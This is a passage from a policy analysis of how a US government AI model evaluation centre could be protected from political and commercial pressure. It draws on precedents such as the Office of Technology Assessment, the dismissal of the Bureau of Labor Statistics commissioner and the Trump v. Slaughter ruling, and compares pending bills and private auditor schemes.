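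Good performance seems to offer little protection. British executive agencies that missed their targets between 1989 and 2012 were no more likely to close than those that met them, but ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created. O'Leary (2015) found that when a new British government reviewed its public bodies in 2010, it was five times as likely to mark advisory bodies for abolition or merger as other types. He found no significant effect of political turnover, so the British evidence on party politics is mixed.

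### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had most of the features in the table. Congress created it by law in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology. The office belonged to the legislative branch, so the White House did not review its budget. Six Democrats and six Republicans from the two houses oversaw it, and its director had a six-year term.

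OTA's staff tried to stay neutral by putting people with opposing interests on advisory panels, sending drafts to outside reviewers, and describing the likely effects of each policy option without recommending one. They still made some enemies, notably with reports in the 1980s that expressed their doubts about President Reagan's plan for missile defences in space.

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which cost about $22 million a year, and it closed in September 1995. Bias was not the main complaint. Republicans had just won both houses for the first time in 40 years and had promised to cut spending, and closing one of Congress's own offices showed that they would start with themselves. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so the office still legally exists.

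*Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate* (2012) compares OTA with three other agencies that Congress tried to close in the 1980s or 1990s. Only the National Endowment for the Arts survived, although its grants to artists had offended many conservatives. The article attributes the endowment's survival partly to a strong network of outside supporters. OTA mostly served congressional committees, and few people elsewhere would miss it. Its neutrality may even have reduced its support, because a report that treats every option fairly gives no side much reason to defend the agency that published it.

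OTA's protections were aimed at presidents, but it was Congress that closed it. Outside defenders, like the physicists who supported the standards bureau during the battery additive dispute, would have helped OTA more than another clause in its statute. The American centre has supporters in both parties, and companies value it as their contact in government, though their support might fade if it published damaging results about their models.

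### Fixed terms and limits on removal

A fixed term, meant to let officials outlast the government that appointed them, does little unless the law also limits the reasons for dismissal. Even then, a president can win control of a board by filling seats as they fall vacant. Lewis cites research finding that presidents typically needed only about two years to do this at the National Labor Relations Board, whose members have fixed terms.

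A fixed term can be a weak protection, as it was at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces America's employment figures. Its commissioner has a four-year term, but the law lets the president end it early. On 1 August 2025 the bureau estimated that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. Within hours, President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, whom the Senate had confirmed by 86 votes to 8 the year before. He called the figures "rigged" but offered no evidence.

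### Whether the job figures changed

The bureau surveys about 120,000 businesses and public agencies each month. It publishes a first estimate before all the replies are in and revises it twice as more arrive. Even with every reply in, the estimated monthly change in jobs would have a sampling margin of error of about 130,000 either way, at 90% confidence. The revisions of August 2025 were unusually large, but late replies and updated seasonal adjustments can produce revisions without any manipulation. William Beach, whom Trump appointed commissioner in his first term, said the commissioner sees the figures only once they are complete.

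McEntarfer's deputy, the career official William Wiatrowski, took over. A month later the bureau reported only 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June's small gain to a loss of 13,000. It then announced that there were probably 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than it had estimated. The White House welcomed the larger correction, because most of the period fell under President Biden, but it is unlikely to have wanted the June loss.

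No public evidence suggests that the dismissal changed a statistic. The staff used methods they had settled beforehand, and outsiders had a good way to check the figures. Almost every employer reports its payroll to a state for unemployment insurance, and the bureau corrects its survey against those records once a year. Anyone who inflated the monthly figures would eventually have to explain why they didn't match the payroll records.

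The Senate's power to reject a nominee probably protected the Bureau of Labor Statistics more than the commissioner's four-year term did. Trump's first choice for the next commissioner was E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. The White House withdrew his nomination at the end of September 2025, after some Republican senators had shown little enthusiasm for it.

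An AI evaluation body could copy the bureau's settled methods, but it has nothing like the states' payroll records to check its results against.

### What the law allows after *Slaughter*

The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 makes it much harder to put strong limits on removing officials into law. The court voted six to three to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. Dozens of other agencies have boards with similar protections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), those protections now appear precarious wherever a board uses executive power, for instance by issuing binding rules or taking companies to court.

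The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, is the main exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court ruled against Trump's attempt to dismiss one of the bank's governors. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the central bank's distinct history. An AI evaluation body could not claim a similar history. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls the ruling narrow, and says the court found that the administration had not let the governor argue her case.

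An AI evaluation body might have a different argument for independence. In *Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an older distinction between taking people to court, which is executive power, and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. Testing models with their developers' consent and publishing the results looks more like the second kind of power. The body's claim to independence would weaken if Congress also let it license auditors or punish developers. This somewhat favours a body that only measures, but the court did not decide how far the distinction goes.

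The court also did not settle the status of "inferior officers", who work under someone the president appoints. The centre's director would probably be one. Earlier decisions let Congress restrict the dismissal of some inferior officers, but the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have cast doubt on them.

Congress could instead require the Senate to confirm the director, or put a board in charge and require a quorum or a supermajority before it can act. A board split between the parties might then need at least one vote from each to change a testing method. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can slow or stop an agency, which would be a serious problem for evaluators trying to report on a model within a week of its release.

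Congress could also put the testers in the legislative branch. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* interprets the ruling as leaving this option open. The Government Accountability Office is already in that branch, and its head serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. A president could not dismiss testers there, but a hostile Congress could defund them, as it did OTA.

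### A legal duty to publish

A duty to publish works because people notice when findings are withheld. The law requires the Bureau of Labor Statistics to publish employment figures at least once a month, and the government announces the release dates well in advance, so markets and journalists would notice a missing report that morning. The FDA's published review files similarly let readers see when a manager overruled the scientists.

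The American centre has no such duty. A public list of every completed evaluation, even without scores, would have made it easier to tell whether the June 2026 instruction to stop publishing had taken effect.

A duty to publish covers only measurements that were made. The United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025 because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey was not carried out that month during the government shutdown. Similarly, officials who choose what an AI evaluation body tests could avoid an awkward result by leaving out the test that might produce it, without having to suppress anything.

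### Money for several years

OTA's closure shows why supporters of evaluation bodies want money that doesn't depend on a yearly vote. American law separates authorisation, which permits spending, from appropriation, which provides the money. A law can authorise $20 million a year for the centre, but Congress can still appropriate nothing.

In Lewis's study, agencies whose budgets avoided normal White House review lasted about four times as long as others. That group includes government corporations and bodies in the legislative branch, so the exemption may explain only part of the difference. It also doesn't protect a body from Congress, which defunded OTA.

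The American centre's funding has so far been stable without special protection. Congress gave it $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The total did not fall under Trump, which is some evidence of bipartisan support, but it also did not rise as the number of models worth testing grew.

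Fees from developers would make the centre less dependent on Congress but more dependent on the companies it tests. A mandatory fee at a rate set by law would be safer than one a company could stop paying after a bad result.

### Protection for career staff

Most permanent federal employees can appeal if an agency dismisses them, and the agency has to justify its decision. Such rules helped protect the jobs figures, because the people who produced them stayed when the commissioner left. Experienced staff also remember how they ran a test the year before and can object when somebody wants to change it.

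These rules don't stop a government from closing an office, moving its staff or putting them on leave, as the EPA's scientists found in 2025. Appeals go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and the Supreme Court has allowed Trump to dismiss its members, the ABA Journal reports. In February 2026 his administration completed a rule that lets the president remove most appeal rights from an estimated 50,000 jobs that influence policy. Supporters and critics of pure measurement disagree about whether people who design AI tests influence policy, and under this rule the answer could affect those people's job security.

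Career protections may also work less well for AI evaluators than for economists. Michael Kratsios told Congress in July 2026 that the centre needs to attract talented people for "tours of duty", because they can earn far more elsewhere. Someone who plans to leave in two years has less to lose by objecting to interference, but may hope to work next for a company whose model they are testing.

### Three bills in Congress

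Three proposals would give the American centre a basis in law. The House science committee unanimously approved the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) in June. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a much broader discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican who also sponsors the committee's bill, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* in February (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026).

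| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act | Future of AI Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding it authorises | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029, plus fees | No figure in the section on the centre |
| Duration | Five years | Three years | No end date in that section |
| Publication | Must publish guidance; may publish evaluations | Must publish summaries of audit findings, with redactions | Must publish guidance; may release combined, anonymous data |
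| Who is in charge | A director appointed by the commerce secretary | A director appointed by the commerce secretary | NIST's director |
| New limits on removal | None | None | None |
| Enforcement | None | Can refer cases to the attorney general, who can seek fines | No new power |
| Progress | Approved by a House committee | Discussion draft | Introduced in the Senate |

None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities. This may not hurt the centre, because the disagreement so far has been mainly about how much more funding to give it. Roll Call reports that Obernolte proposed an amendment raising the committee bill's figure to $100 million, then withdrew it. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she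 would have supported it. Kratsios told Obernolte that the centre could use more resources, though he did not endorse a figure. A new bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

The end dates remove some of the protection a statute gives. Opponents of an agency created by law normally have to pass another law to close it, but if the original law has an end date, they only have to block its renewal. If Congress passed the Great American AI Act in early 2027, the centre's legal basis would expire in early 2030, about a year into the next presidency.

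Both House proposals would require the centre to evaluate American models as well as those from foreign rivals, which would limit a government's freedom to test only Chinese models. Neither proposal would make the centre publish its results on particular models. Information from a company would stay confidential unless the company agreed to release it, and a developer could argue that this rule covers an unreleased model's scores. The Future of AI Innovation Act would let companies decide which of their material is confidential.

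The House proposals also separate measurement from policy more strictly than usual. No federal, state or local government could regulate an activity using information that a company gave the centre about it. That should make developers more willing to cooperate. But if the centre learned from a company's confidential data that its model was dangerous, a regulator would have to establish the danger from other evidence.

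Both House proposals would leave the White House room to influence the tests, because each requires the centre's director to consult the president's science adviser (currently Kratsios), the Pentagon and other agencies. The Great American AI Act expressly requires this consultation on the design of evaluation methods. Consultation can bring in useful expertise, especially on classified threats, but it also gives political officials a regular chance to argue for an easier or harder test.

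### Testing outside government

Some people would move the testing out of government. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The staff of these centres are not federal employees, so a president cannot appoint or dismiss them. But a federal agency sponsors each centre under a renewable agreement that lasts up to five years. The agency pays for the work, decides what to commission, and can decline to renew the agreement.

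Licensed verification organisations would be private bodies that check AI systems against official criteria. At present, developers usually decide whether to have an outside evaluation, and often pay for it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have limited evaluators' access to information and demanded results very quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring independent evaluators into their companies with access similar to an employee's. That would help with access, but there are already disputes over what the evaluators may publish.

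From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of advanced models to have an independent audit every year. A California law passed in September 2026 lets the state recognise qualified verification organisations but does not require developers to use them. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five such organisations.

The Great American AI Act would have the centre license private auditors, who would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, such as a cyberattack that kills more than 50 people. The draft's definition of acceptable risk mitigation gives no formula for weighing the two, so an auditor would have to decide how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. The Red Book committee wanted public officials to make that choice. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that lawmakers decide which risks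 need checking and that auditors apply the criteria they are given.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers who opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. A developer could not choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor would not lose a client by reporting bad news.

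Pollution control provides good evidence for this idea. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay their own environmental auditors, who reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These changes cut such false reports by about 80%, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things together, so random assignment alone might do less. They also had a great advantage over AI evaluators, because a second inspector could measure the same chimney again.

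The clearinghouse would withstand commercial pressure better than political pressure. Garcia and Siegel Singh cite *Slaughter* as a reason to rely on private auditors, since the ruling makes independent federal agencies harder to sustain. But their clearinghouse would be a federal body too. A president might not be able to dismiss an auditor, but could probably dismiss whoever runs the clearinghouse, and the replacement could accredit friendlier auditors or assign them to favoured companies. Developers could also refuse to opt in.

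Separate state systems would be harder for one government to capture, because a president does not appoint the officials in Illinois or California who approve auditors. The independence of these systems depends on Congress not overriding state law. The Great American AI Act would replace many state rules on developing AI models with federal ones and put the licensing of auditors under a director whom the president's commerce secretary appoints.
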